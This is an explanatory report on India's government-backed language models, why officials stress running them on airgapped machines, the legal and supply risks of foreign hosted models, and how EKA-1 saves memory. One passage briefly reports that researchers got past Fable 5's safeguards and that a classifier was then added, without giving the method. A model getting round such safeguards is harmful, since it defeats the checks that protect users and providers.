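# Airgapped sovereign AI models for Indian defence and government use

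## The November 2026 releases and what was said about offline use

An airgapped system is a computer or network with no connection to the internet or to any less trusted network. Armed forces and intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive files on such systems. The best-known AI language models are awkward for them because those models run on their makers' servers and users reach them over the internet. On 3 November 2026 the Indian government released three language models that Indian companies had built with its support: EKA-1, Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B. The senior civil servant at the launch singled out the models' ability to run on machines with no outside connection.

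A language model consists of a large file of numbers and a program that does arithmetic with them. The numbers are called weights, or parameters, and their values are set during training. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and it repeats the arithmetic for each new token it writes. Anyone who has the file, the program and a powerful enough computer can run the model without a network connection.

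Using a model usually requires a network connection because the developer keeps the weights. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so users send every question and attached document there. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run them under a licence. Running a model on machines the organisation controls is called on-premises use. This is a weaker condition than airgapping, because a ministry's own server room may have an internet connection.

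A sovereign model is one that a country can build, run and change without another country's permission, though models can meet this standard to different degrees. ZenteiQ trained its two Dhīr models on Google Cloud's Tensor Processing Units, Google's own AI chips, according to the news agency ANI's launch report, which Webindia123 carried as *MeitY unveils indigenous AI Models EKA-1, Dhr 2B and 5B* (2026). Indian officials present the models as a gain in autonomy, but an American company supplied the hardware used to train them. Running the finished models doesn't require Google's chips.

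Sovereignty and airgapping are separate properties, because airgapping depends on how a model is installed rather than on which country it comes from. A ministry that wants summaries of its Hindi files could download NANDA 87B, a Hindi-English open-weight model from a university in Abu Dhabi, which Outlook Business described in *Abu Dhabi's G42 Launches Largest Hindi Language AI Model, NANDA 87B*. If its staff carried the weights on a disk to a sealed network and ran them there, the ministry would have a foreign model on an airgapped system. The staff could instead paste the files into Indus, the chatbot app of the Indian company Sarvam AI. That model is Indian, but it is hosted, so the contents of the files would leave the building. The ministry could also run the same Indian models airgapped, because Sarvam publishes the weights of its 30-billion and 105-billion-parameter models, as CIOL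 reported in *Sarvam launches open weight AI models built for multilingual India*.

### The IndiaAI Mission

All three November models came out of the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). The government launched it in March 2024 with an outlay of ₹10,372 crore (about 104 billion rupees), Lokmat Times (2026) reported. The money covers much more than language models. Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission* lists seven pillars, including datasets, applications, training for individuals and cheap computing.

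Computing matters most to a small company that wants to train a model from scratch. Training takes thousands of hours on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, and few Indian startups could pay market rates for them. The Mission signs up commercial providers and subsidises the rent, which Kotak Neo put at about ₹65 to ₹67 an hour after the subsidy. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports the totals so far that Jitin Prasada, a junior minister at MeitY, gave parliament in August 2026, which were 15 providers, 237 approved projects and 9.3 million GPU hours. A thousand GPUs running nonstop would take about thirteen months to provide that many hours. The government had also ordered a large AI computer for a data centre in Delhi.

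Reports give the number of developers the Mission chose as either 12 or 20 because they count different things at different dates. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, wrote in February 2026 that the Mission had received more than 500 proposals and selected 12 startups across its first two phases, including Sarvam, ZenteiQ and Soket AI, the maker of EKA-1. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, told parliament in July that the Mission had selected 20 proposals, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission*, and Prasada repeated that number in August.

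How 12 organisations became 20 proposals is less clear. The Mission may have picked more developers after February, or some organisations may hold more than one proposal. In December, the trade news site Evertiq still described Soket as one of 12 selected organisations in *Soket AI raises $27M seed round to build frontier AI from India* (2026), which fits the second explanation unless the description was out of date. The 20 proposals divide into 12 large models and 8 small ones, but the 12 large models probably do not match the 12 organisations, because ZenteiQ is one of those organisations and the models it has released are small.

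Sarvam alone received about ₹246.7 crore in money and computing support, according to the Press Information Bureau. Prasada told parliament that the developers keep the intellectual property in what they build. The state's control over these models therefore comes from licences and Indian law, not ownership. By August, before the November releases, the Mission's results already included Sarvam's two large models, a speech-to-speech model from Gnani AI, a video generator from Avataar AI and multilingual models from BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay.

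### The release of 3 November

MeitY presented the new models at an event with its senior officials and the heads of both companies, Rediff reported in *IndiaAI Mission Boosts National Autonomy With New Indigenous AI Models* (2026).

EKA-1 comes from Soket AI, a Bengaluru company founded in 2019. According to Soket's *EKA-1 Technical Report*, the model has 26.3 billion parameters and uses about 3.6 billion of them for each token. Soket built it for mathematics, coding, reasoning and "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps and uses other software.

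ANI reported that EKA-1 supports more than 100 Indian and international languages, as well as programming languages. Soket AI's own figures for the training text are 39 natural languages and 100 programming languages, so most of the hundred are programming languages. The official statement claimed only that EKA-1 covers English and all 22 scheduled languages listed in India's constitution. That claim is compatible with the technical report, and it is the one that matters to a government office. ANI also gave a higher figure for the amount of training text, 7.5 trillion tokens, while Soket reports 6.5 trillion for the main training run. Later training stages may account for the difference.

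Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B are much smaller, with roughly two and five billion parameters. Both work in English and ten Indian languages. Each is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the weights for each token. ZenteiQ's selling point is that they run on a phone with no internet connection. Makhana Mornings reported in *India's new AI models put language coverage and offline use in focus* (2026) that a compressed version of Dhīr 2B takes up 1.21 GB.

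The same small news site reviewed ZenteiQ's product page and found the company fairly frank about the limits of its Dhīr models. The models handle only text. ZenteiQ had tested how well they follow instructions only in English, so it was unclear how well they do so in the ten Indian languages. The company said the models were weak at recalling facts without a source, and it advised users to supply authoritative reference material and have a person review anything consequential. A full technical report was still to come.

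Officials and developers named different uses for the two families. Abhishek Upperwal, Soket's chief executive, said the company had tailored EKA-1 to Indian banking, financial services and cybersecurity, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026). The official statement, as IANS relayed it, proposed the Dhīr models for "offline-capable, document-grounded automation" and for finding information in defence, government, industry and education, especially where connectivity is poor or material is sensitive. "Document-grounded" means that the model answers from passages supplied with the question. Given what ZenteiQ concedes about factual recall, this is probably the only sensible way to use a model of this size for official work. A month later, on 3 December, Evertiq reported that Soket was also developing EKA-1 for defence and legal services.

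These are all intended uses. Neither ANI nor IANS named a ministry, bank or military unit already running one of the models. CFi.CN's *印度政府2700万重金支持 Soket本土AI模型突围* (2026), a brief item from a Chinese financial news site, reports that Soket's founder has spoken of work with defence and banking organisations but said the company had no paying customers yet. The sourcing is thin, but it would not be unusual for a company with a month-old model to have no customers.

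The weights were not all released on launch day, either. ZenteiQ said at the launch that it was releasing Dhīr's weights through AIKosh, the Mission's public platform for datasets and models, under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets users run, change and resell the model with few conditions. S. Krishnan, the Secretary of MeitY and its top civil servant, said all three models were accessible there. But Soket did not release EKA-1's open weights until around 1 December, when Business Standard reported the release in *IndiaAI Mission leads $27 million seed round in Soket AI* (2026). For the first four weeks, an agency that wanted to try EKA-1 on an airgapped machine would apparently have had to ask Soket for it.

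### Why Krishnan stressed airgapped use, and why the developers did

Krishnan gave a business reason, saying that the models could run in airgapped environments and that this would make possible much more "enterprise-based artificial intelligence, which thus far hasn't really taken off", as Webindia123 reported. Enterprise AI here means AI used in the daily work of companies and other large organisations, rather than consumer chatbots. *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) also led with the models' airgapped use.

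Krishnan's argument from a slow market to a new kind of model works only if Indian organisations have held back because they would not send their data to an outside server. That is plausible for a bank, but he did not state this assumption in the reported remarks, and ANI's report has no figures on how many firms use AI or what stops the rest. Cost, poor accuracy in Indian languages and a shortage of engineers could also explain the slow market, and an air gap would not fix any of them.

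Sarvam's weights had been free to download since March, and foreign open-weight models were also available, so an Indian company that wanted a model on a sealed network could already have one. If the lack of such models had been the main obstacle, it had disappeared months before the November launch. The new models might be cheaper to deploy, since a model that fits on a phone or a single workstation needs much less hardware than one with 105 billion parameters.

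Krishnan's second point at the launch was that home-built models strengthen India's strategic autonomy. Unlike his first point, this is a reason to choose an Indian model. A company that only wants to keep its data on its own premises would do as well with NANDA or any other foreign open-weight model of the same quality.

Soket and its partners talk about control, most clearly in an announcement from Pennant Technologies, a banking software company that has invested in Soket. *Pennant Technologies Invests USD 2 Million in Soket AI* (2026), which Business Standard published as sponsored content, described Project EKA, the programme behind EKA-1, as designed for on-premises and airgapped use. Pennant's chief executive, Rama Raju, saw a need for Indian-built models that banks and other regulated firms could keep on their own machines and govern by their own rules. A bank could meet that need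 with an ordinary on-premises server, without an air gap. Upperwal told Evertiq's readers that a country's autonomy will depend on building and controlling its own intelligence.

ZenteiQ gave a different reason. Its chief executive, Prof. Sashikumar, said that running a model on a phone improves privacy, security and accessibility, because the model works without the cloud and the user's data stays on the device. This is an argument for offline use, which is less strict than an air gap. A phone that can answer questions with no signal still has a radio and will reconnect when it finds a network. That suits a clerk in a district with bad coverage, but an army headquarters would want a machine that cannot connect at all. The official statement covered both cases by referring to low-connectivity or sensitive environments, but a buyer has to know which one applies.

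### Chariot-1

Three weeks later, on 26 November, Krishnan launched Chariot-1, another set of Mission-backed models, from the company Chariot Artificial Intelligence. It includes a language model and a text-to-speech model that speaks English and ten Indian languages. The official statement, as reported in IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), was mostly about research. One technique, IndicShift, maps 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto a shared alphabet of 350 letters, so the model can use what it learns in one language when reading another. A sentence takes less computing to process when it is split into fewer tokens, and Chariot reports that Indian text then needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than with OpenAI's GPT tokeniser.

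A second technique, Nested Training, produces three sizes of model together, which Chariot says is 62 per cent faster than training them one by one. The sizes are for data centres, laptops, smartphones and "edge" devices, which are small computers close to where data is produced. Chariot-1's makers promoted its Indian languages and the range of machines it fits, and IANS's report doesn't mention offline or airgapped use. However, a model that fits on a laptop can usually run there without a network, so Chariot-1 may suit airgapped use as well as EKA-1 does.

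## The case against relying on an outside AI provider

An Indian ministry that uses a hosted model depends on a company it does not control. The company receives the text of every question, can stop the service, and may withhold its strongest model from Indian users. Since July 2025, Indian users have both lost service and been denied access to a company's strongest model. Concern about data is based more on what foreign law allows than on any known leak.

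### What happens to one question

In *GoI afraid of using foreign GenAI in absence of Indian ones?*, Bordoloi (2025) imagines a senior Defence Ministry official who repeatedly asks a language model about hypersonic missiles and their range. The official might also attach a draft briefing note.

The app on the official's computer first puts together a request containing the question, the text of the note, the official's account details and the office's network address. The request usually also includes the whole conversation so far, because the model keeps no memory between requests.

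The ministry's computer encrypts the request before sending it. Someone tapping the line could see which provider the ministry was contacting, when, and roughly how much text it sent, but couldn't read the text. The provider's server then decrypts the request, because the model has to run on the unencrypted text.

Other programs may process the request before the model does. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how this American company screens requests to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, check each request for signs of a cyberattack. If they block a request, the company tells the user and sends it to a different model, Opus 4.8. A question about missile ranges would probably pass this check, but the provider's machines would still have handled it in readable form.

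An outside provider can keep copies of a ministry's exchanges with a model, even if the replies are encrypted when they are sent back. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company requires customer data from Fable to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and admits that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". During those 30 days, staff investigating misuse could presumably read a briefing note that a ministry had submitted, and so could an intruder who broke into the company's systems. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Fable 5 through their cloud services, and a ministry that bought it that way would have a second company handling its text.

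A few months of questions from one Defence Ministry account could show an outside AI provider which system a team is studying and what it has failed to work out. A single question about hypersonic missiles reveals very little, since students and journalists ask the same things. Deleting names from each question wouldn't hide what the questions reveal together.

The usual safeguard is a contract in which the provider agrees not to train on the customer's data or not to store it after replying. Large customers can often negotiate such terms, which reduce the risk considerably because logs that were never kept can't be stolen. But the customer can't easily check that the provider complies, and the terms may not apply to the next model. Anthropic introduced its retention rule with Fable, so a ministry that wanted the newest model had to accept new terms or stay with an older one.

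Encryption only partly protects text sent to an outside provider. A ministry can hold the keys to its stored files so that the provider can't read them, but the text must be readable while the model is processing it. Some chips can keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside a sealed part of the processor. This makes snooping by the provider's staff much harder, but the ministry must then trust the chip's maker and the provider's software. If the ministry runs the model on its own machines, it doesn't need to send the text to anyone.

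### What the CLOUD Act allows

American law matters because American companies run most of the leading hosted models. Before 2018, these companies could argue that a US warrant did not cover data they kept abroad. Microsoft argued this about a customer's emails on a server in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed. The Justice Department took the case to the Supreme Court. Wall, Blanco and colleagues asked in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* whether a provider must hand over messages it controls "even if the provider has decided to store that material abroad".

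Congress settled the matter in 2018, before the court had ruled, by passing the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act). Its key section, reproduced in FindLaw's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, applies to companies that provide electronic communication or remote computing services. When the law requires these companies to preserve or disclose customer data in their "possession, custody, or control", they must comply even if the data is stored outside the United States. A company that runs a language model for customers over the internet very probably counts as a provider of remote computing services.

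The test is therefore who controls the data. If an American company answered the official's question from a data centre in Mumbai and kept a log there, a US warrant could cover the log. A US court would normally have no jurisdiction over an Indian company that ran the same data centre and had no American business, so American investigators would have to ask the Indian government for help.

The Act does not let American officials browse foreign data, so it is narrower than its critics sometimes suggest. GovInfo's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* requires the government to get a warrant under the rules of criminal procedure for the contents of messages that a provider has stored for 180 days or less. A judge has to find probable cause that the material is evidence of a crime. The provider can object that the order conflicts with another country's law, though the court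 may reject the objection. Unless an order to preserve data arrives first, a contract that bars storage also helps, because the provider can't disclose a log it never made.

The CLOUD Act poses little practical risk to most government work. An American prosecutor is unlikely to want a district office's pension files, but much more likely to want records about a defence contract under investigation for bribery or a company suspected of evading US sanctions. The Act is mainly a tool for criminal investigators, while American intelligence agencies work under separate surveillance laws. A defence ministry has more reason to worry about those laws, and a promise about criminal warrants would not reassure it.

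In May 2026, Indian officials were pressing for Anthropic's Claude models to be hosted in India, according to a MoneyControl report relayed in Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*. They argued that banks, telecom companies and critical infrastructure could not use AI hosted abroad because of jurisdiction, compliance and national security concerns. This may have been an early position, since another outlet's report, summarised by Business Today (2026), quoted unnamed sources who called the meetings with Anthropic exploratory and "not about policy formulation".

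Hosting Claude in India would put the servers within reach of Indian courts and inspectors, and it could satisfy Indian rules on where certain data must stay. But American jurisdiction would still apply if Anthropic or an American cloud company controlled the machines.

### Losing the service

Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, runs a refinery that can process 400,000 barrels a day. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned it in a new round of measures against Russia over the war in Ukraine. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) quoted its complaint that Microsoft was restricting access to "its own data, proprietary tools, and products" even though Nayara had paid for its licences in full.

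Neither India nor the United States, where Microsoft is based, had imposed these sanctions. Nayara had bought the services from Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, according to ThePrint. Even so, the EU's decision led Microsoft to cut off an Indian customer. Nayara's lawyers argued that its licences were valid and that Microsoft should have given notice.

The court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Two days later, just before the hearing, Microsoft restored Outlook, Teams and its cloud tools, and Nayara withdrew the case. *Nayara Withdraws Lawsuit as Microsoft Restores Services* (Yadav, 2025) reports that the judge left Nayara free to return to court if Microsoft suspended its services again. The court never decided whether Microsoft was entitled to suspend them, so the next Indian customer in this position has no ruling to rely on.

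The damage from the suspension is harder to establish. Nayara cut production at the refinery that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributed the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. Once the service was back, Nayara itself gave a much milder account than in its court complaint, saying that its business had not been disrupted and its data was intact.

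The episode also shows that a second supplier can keep people working but cannot restore their records unless they have already made their own copies. Outlook Business reports that the Indian company Rediff gave Nayara basic email during the suspension but could not recover the messages and files that Microsoft held.

Eleven months after Nayara lost its email and office software, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using two AI models, Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order, issued under export control law, at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June 2026, three days after the models were released. It applied even to foreign nationals who were inside the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users worldwide.

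The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards to identify software flaws. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said the flaws were minor and already known. In Anthropic's later tests, several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after being unavailable for 19 days. Its new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding work.

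In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the American use of export controls. The order applied to people rather than places, so Indian users would have lost Fable even if Anthropic had already been hosting it in India, as officials had asked in May.

Using several suppliers would have worked well on 12 June. The order covered two Anthropic models, and the company's other models and its competitors' stayed available. An agency whose software could switch between models might have lost only an afternoon of work. This protection weakens if Washington issues a wider order, because all American suppliers are subject to the same government. Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, also reports that companies moving to a new model have to repeat their testing, retrain and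 obtain fresh regulatory approval.

An open-weight model on the agency's own machines avoids most of these risks, even if the model is foreign. The developer can refuse to release the next version, but it can't delete the agency's copy. The agency should still check the software around the model, because a program that must confirm its licence with its maker every month can fail if the maker's server stops responding, even when the program runs locally.

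The Indian government reacted within days. Kumar, in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, cites an Economic Times report that officials had begun work on AI infrastructure under domestic control. They asked NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy. The IndiaAI Mission's next phase would aim to build more data centres in India, according to the report. These would help with future disputes over data and could run Indian or open-weight models, but they would not restore access to a model that its American owner had switched off.

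### The model India could not get

Anthropic had already held back a model in April. Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns* reports that the company called Claude Mythos Preview a "watershed moment for cybersecurity" and said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Because such a model can help people either fix flaws or exploit them, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, to secure important software.

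Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among the partners in the April announcement, but no Indian company. Officials worried that the model could quickly find weaknesses in banks and in UPI, the payment system Indians use for everyday transfers. Those with access to the model could fix their software first.

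*India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* (Kumar, 2026) reported that Indian officials were negotiating with Washington and at Anthropic's headquarters by the end of April. In early June, Anthropic gave a small number of Indian organisations access to Mythos, though Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* could not name them. Raj (2026), in Business Standard's Hindi edition, said that Indian security agencies and IT companies would use the model to look for weaknesses in the country's digital infrastructure.

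The American order of 12 June came less than a week later. It covered the new Mythos 5, but Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so the Indian organisations may have kept Mythos Preview. In July, however, the Indian government was still asking for access, and accounts differ on why it had to wait. Gupta wrote that Washington had lifted its restrictions on Fable but kept those on Mythos 5. Anthropic announced that the controls on both models had ended, but it had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and was still working with the US government on access for foreign partners.

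Krishnan, the MeitY secretary, said India could not wait for that process. CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, set up a "war room" where it used other AI models to test code and fix flaws, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). Krishnan called the work a dry run for Mythos's arrival.

Krishnan put the substitutes at 60 to 70 per cent, but reports disagree about what he was measuring. Gupta quotes him as saying that the other models were 60 to 70 per cent as capable as Mythos, while Prokerala reports him as saying that existing models could carry out 60 to 70 per cent of the testing. These claims differ because a model could handle most routine checks and still miss the few flaws that only Mythos would find, and an attacker needs only one of those. Krishnan doesn't appear to have named the test behind the figure.

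The government also turned to the IndiaAI Mission's developers. In mid-July, Angel One's *Indian Government Working with Sarvam and BharatGen for Mythos-like AI Models* (2026), a stockbroker's summary of an Economic Times report, said that officials had asked Sarvam and BharatGen to refine their existing models until they matched Mythos. The finished models would run on secure government-operated computers to protect critical infrastructure. Meanwhile, the government was using a mix of open models for this work, including Sarvam's.

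This was a very ambitious request. Anthropic says only the most skilled human security experts are better than Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting flaws, and further training is unlikely to bring a much weaker model to that level. Sarvam seems to have reached a similar conclusion about size. In November it was planning a trillion-parameter model, about ten times the size of its largest so far, for cybersecurity and other work that it says small models cannot do.

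CERT-In eventually got access to Mythos. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* reported that IT ministry sources confirmed this on 3 November, the day MeitY launched EKA-1 and the Dhīr models. The sources said the agency would "slowly route anything we want to test" to the model because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". This caution makes sense because if CERT-In sends a payment system's code to a hosted model and the model finds a vulnerability, the first record of it may be on a foreign company's server.

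On-premises machines or an Indian data centre would not have helped in those seven months, because India had no copy of the model to run on them. A country in that position needs a comparable model of its own, a good relationship with the country that has one, or a willingness to make do with what it has. India has tried all three at once.

### The "digital colony" argument

At the Bengaluru Tech Summit on 17 November, Sarvam co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned that India risked becoming a digital colony if it rented AI from abroad instead of building its own, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said, comparing this to the colonial trade in which India exported cotton and imported cloth. He argued that Indians' questions leave the country and train foreign models, which improve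 and attract more Indian users.

The argument is weaker for data than for cotton, because India can send a copy of its data abroad and still train its own models on the original. A ministry's contract can also forbid the provider from training on its data, which breaks the loop that Raghavan describes. His point about dependence is stronger. A country that can't build models has to accept other countries' terms, as the Mythos negotiations illustrate.

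Soket's Upperwal made the same point, saying that a country's autonomy depends on controlling its own intelligence. According to Evertiq, the remark comes from a press release about Soket's $27 million funding round, which the IndiaAI Mission led.

Both men sell what they recommend. According to Firstpost, Raghavan has said that Sarvam plans to earn its money from companies and governments. On the day of his speech, Sarvam was promoting Token Factory, a service that runs AI models for customers on chips in India. Their argument may still be right, but a buyer should expect them to play down the drawbacks of a weaker model.

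Sarvam's Token Factory also complicates the argument. Bordoloi (2026), in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, counted eight models in its catalogue, six of them Chinese and one Sarvam's own. Critics objected that a company with a lot of public money was using subsidised chips mainly to serve Chinese models. Bordoloi defended this as a sensible way to pay for research, since the models are cheap and capable and their licences allow Sarvam to offer them. He also thinks India should stop trying to copy OpenAI or DeepSeek, because the race is too expensive and too fast for a newcomer to catch up.

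The service addresses some of the risks Raghavan raised. A Chinese open-weight model on an Indian company's servers does not have to send anything to China, and its developer can't switch it off. But the service does not improve India's ability to build such a model, which was his main point. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of the firm AI&Beyond, told Gupta that Washington might also see widespread use of Chinese models as a geopolitical signal.

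Others would rather negotiate. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, said "India should not settle for discretionary access" and wants it to ask for the same treatment as American allies, or at least for clear rules. Negotiating would cost far less than building a model to match Mythos. India also has some bargaining power, because it is Anthropic's second-largest market by consumption, according to industry estimates. But either government could later stop honouring an agreement.

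Many Indian companies find the risk acceptable. Anthropic says that Tata Consultancy Services, one of India's largest IT companies, will give Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries and build products with it for banks, hospitals and the public sector.

### Keeping data in India and cutting the network

Keeping data in India and keeping it on a sealed system protect against different things, and there are several steps between the two. Officials and companies often speak of them as if they were the same.

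| Where the model runs | Could a US warrant reach the text? | Could a foreign order stop the service? |
|---|---|---|
| An American company's servers in the US | Yes, if the company keeps a copy | Yes |
| An American company's servers in India | Yes, because the company still controls the copy | Yes |
| An Indian company's servers in India | Normally not, unless the company also does business in the US | Not directly, though its own foreign suppliers could be cut off |
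| The agency's own machines, connected to the internet | Not from a provider, unless the software sends copies out | Not the model itself, but a licence check could fail |
| The agency's own airgapped machines | Not from a provider | No, though repairs and new chips may still come from abroad |

Most of the improvement comes from moving the model to an Indian company's servers or the agency's own. Disconnecting those servers from the network also ensures that no program can send usage reports to its maker, which someone would otherwise have to check at the start and after every update. The stronger reason to disconnect them is to keep intruders out, which is a separate concern from those raised by the CLOUD Act, Nayara and Mythos. A bank that worries only about foreign courts and suspended services can keep its connection.

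An airgapped agency also gives up every hosted model, including the ones it might want most. CERT-In could not use Mythos on an airgapped network unless Anthropic gave it the weights, which Anthropic has shown no sign of doing. CERT-In could keep a separate connected machine for Mythos and decide whether each piece of code was safe to send. Its promise to go slowly suggests a similar approach.

Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (9 November 2026) quoted an unnamed official who said that critical central and state government departments might have to avoid foreign companies' frontier models completely. Officials had also asked defence bodies, which are developing their own airgapped models, to consider using the Mission's models. The official said some Indian models had reached up to 80 per cent of the capacity of the leading models, but did not name a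 test.

Such a rule would depend on the developer's nationality rather than on where the data goes. Depending on its wording, it could allow a department to paste secret files into an Indian company's hosted chatbot but forbid it to run a Chinese open-weight model on an airgapped computer. It would also need an exception for CERT-In, since IT ministry sources had confirmed only six days earlier that the agency had access to Mythos.

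## Running the models without a network, and the chips this takes

A department running a model on a sealed network has to install everything the model needs in advance, because the machine cannot download missing parts later. There are few parts, and most are free. The chips are expensive, and the number needed depends mainly on how much memory the model uses.

### What has to be on the machine

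The largest item needed to run a model offline is the file of weights. The model also needs its tokenizer, a table that splits text into tokens and gives each token a number. EKA-1's table has about 256,000 entries. The weights work only with the numbering that Soket AI used in training, so another model's tokenizer would turn a question into gibberish. Soket AI put the weights and tokenizer on Hugging Face, a public website for AI models, and AIKosh (2026) also lists EKA-1.

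A serving program loads the model's weights into memory, accepts questions and computes the answers. A guide from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, for customers who run their own models describes a typical setup with vLLM, a free serving program, and Open WebUI, a chat page that staff open in a browser. Both can run on a local network. The guide also uses a tool that streams the weights from Amazon's online storage. An airgapped installation would load them from a local disk instead.

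The serving program controls the GPU through a driver from the chip's maker, and each version of the program needs a driver that is recent enough. On a connected machine, an installer downloads whatever is missing. Staff at a sealed site have to find a working combination beforehand, and the safest way is to build an identical machine outside and copy its software across.

When an official types a question, the chat page sends it to the serving program over the local network. The tokenizer turns the text into numbers, and the GPU runs these through every layer of the model to compute a score for each of the 256,000 tokens that could come next. The program picks one of the high-scoring tokens, adds it to the text and repeats this until it picks one that marks the end of the answer.

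Problems usually come from software designed for machines with a network connection. Serving programs normally download a model the first time someone requests it by name, so the installer has to point them to a local folder. Some models also need extra code. AIKosh tags one of Sarvam's models "custom_code", which normally means the serving program must run code supplied with the weights.

A serving program may not support the chosen model. Soket tested several models with vLLM and an alternative, SGLang, but left Param2-17B out of the SGLang tests because SGLang doesn't support it natively. An agency should check that a program supports its model before building a sealed system around that program.

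### How EKA-1 saves memory

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the one below. In most models, about half of the layers use attention. For each new token, an attention layer compares it with every earlier token in the conversation and draws information from the most relevant ones. The serving program stores a record of each earlier token in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating it. The cache grows with every token, and each user needs a separate one.

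EKA-1 has 52 layers, of which only 6 use attention. Another 23 are Mamba-2 layers, which keep a running summary of the text. A Mamba-2 layer holds a block of numbers called its state and updates it at each token:

new state = decay × old state + new information

The layer calculates both the decay and the new information from the current token, so the model can learn to keep an important detail for a long time and discard filler quickly. The state uses the same amount of memory after 60,000 tokens as after 60.

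However, a fixed-size summary loses detail. If an official gives the model a long tender document and asks for the file number on page 3, the Mamba-2 layers may no longer hold the exact digits. Soket kept six attention layers for this kind of precise lookup. An agency can find out whether six are enough for government paperwork only by testing the model on its own documents.

Soket also reduced the data each attention layer stores. An ordinary layer might store 2,048 numbers for each token. EKA-1 uses multi-latent attention, a technique from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which compresses this to 320 numbers. Six such layers store 1,920 numbers per token, or 3,840 bytes at two bytes each, so a full session of 64K tokens (65,536) needs about 252 MB of cache.

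Soket puts the total for such a session at about 0.26 GiB (279 MB), so the Mamba-2 states must take up most of the remaining 27 MB. If all 29 of the Mamba-2 and attention layers were ordinary attention layers of the size above, the same session would need about 7.8 GB, 28 times as much.

The other 23 layers are mixture-of-experts layers. Each contains 128 small networks, called experts, and selects 6 of them for each token, so EKA-1 uses only about 3.6 billion of its 26.3 billion parameters per token. This reduces arithmetic but not memory use, because the next token may need any of the experts and the machine has to keep them all loaded.

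Other developers have also cut back on attention. The Indian company Gnani AI's model, listed on AIKosh as *gnani-evon-v3-30B-A3B*, combines Mamba-2, attention and mixture-of-experts layers. It has 30 billion parameters, close to EKA-1's size. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the American company Liquid AI searched for the best design by running candidates on real hardware with tight limits on memory and delay. The chosen design has only a few attention blocks, and most of the rest are short convolutions, which process a handful of neighbouring tokens at a time. Liquid reports that the resulting model processes and generates text up to twice as fast on ordinary processors as models of similar size.

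### Fitting EKA-1 on one card

Developers usually release weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. At that size, EKA-1's 26.3 billion weights take up 52.6 GB of memory. A hundred users with full 64K-token sessions add 27.9 GB, for a total of 80.5 GB.

Nvidia's H100, the American chip on which Soket trained EKA-1, has 80 GB of memory. The total needed is slightly more than that, and the serving program also needs working memory. Manufacturers often count a card's memory in gibibytes, which are about 7 per cent larger than gigabytes, so the card may have a few gigabytes more than advertised, but this still leaves too little to spare. If an agency set aside 8 GB of the 80 for working memory, it would have room for about 70 full sessions.

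A hundred full sessions would be a very heavy load, however, since 64K tokens of English is roughly the length of a short book. Most questions with a few pages attached need far less. A hundred sessions of 8,000 tokens each would take only about 6 GB on top of the weights, so one card could hold the weights and all the sessions at 16 bits.

Quantisation reduces the memory that the weights take up. The usual method divides them into small groups and stores each weight as one of a few evenly spaced levels. Four bits per weight allow 16 levels. If the weights in a group run from −0.8 to 0.7, the levels are 0.1 apart, and the program stores a weight of 0.337 as 0.3. It also stores the spacing so that it can turn the levels back into weights. The rounding errors across billions of weights make the model somewhat less accurate.

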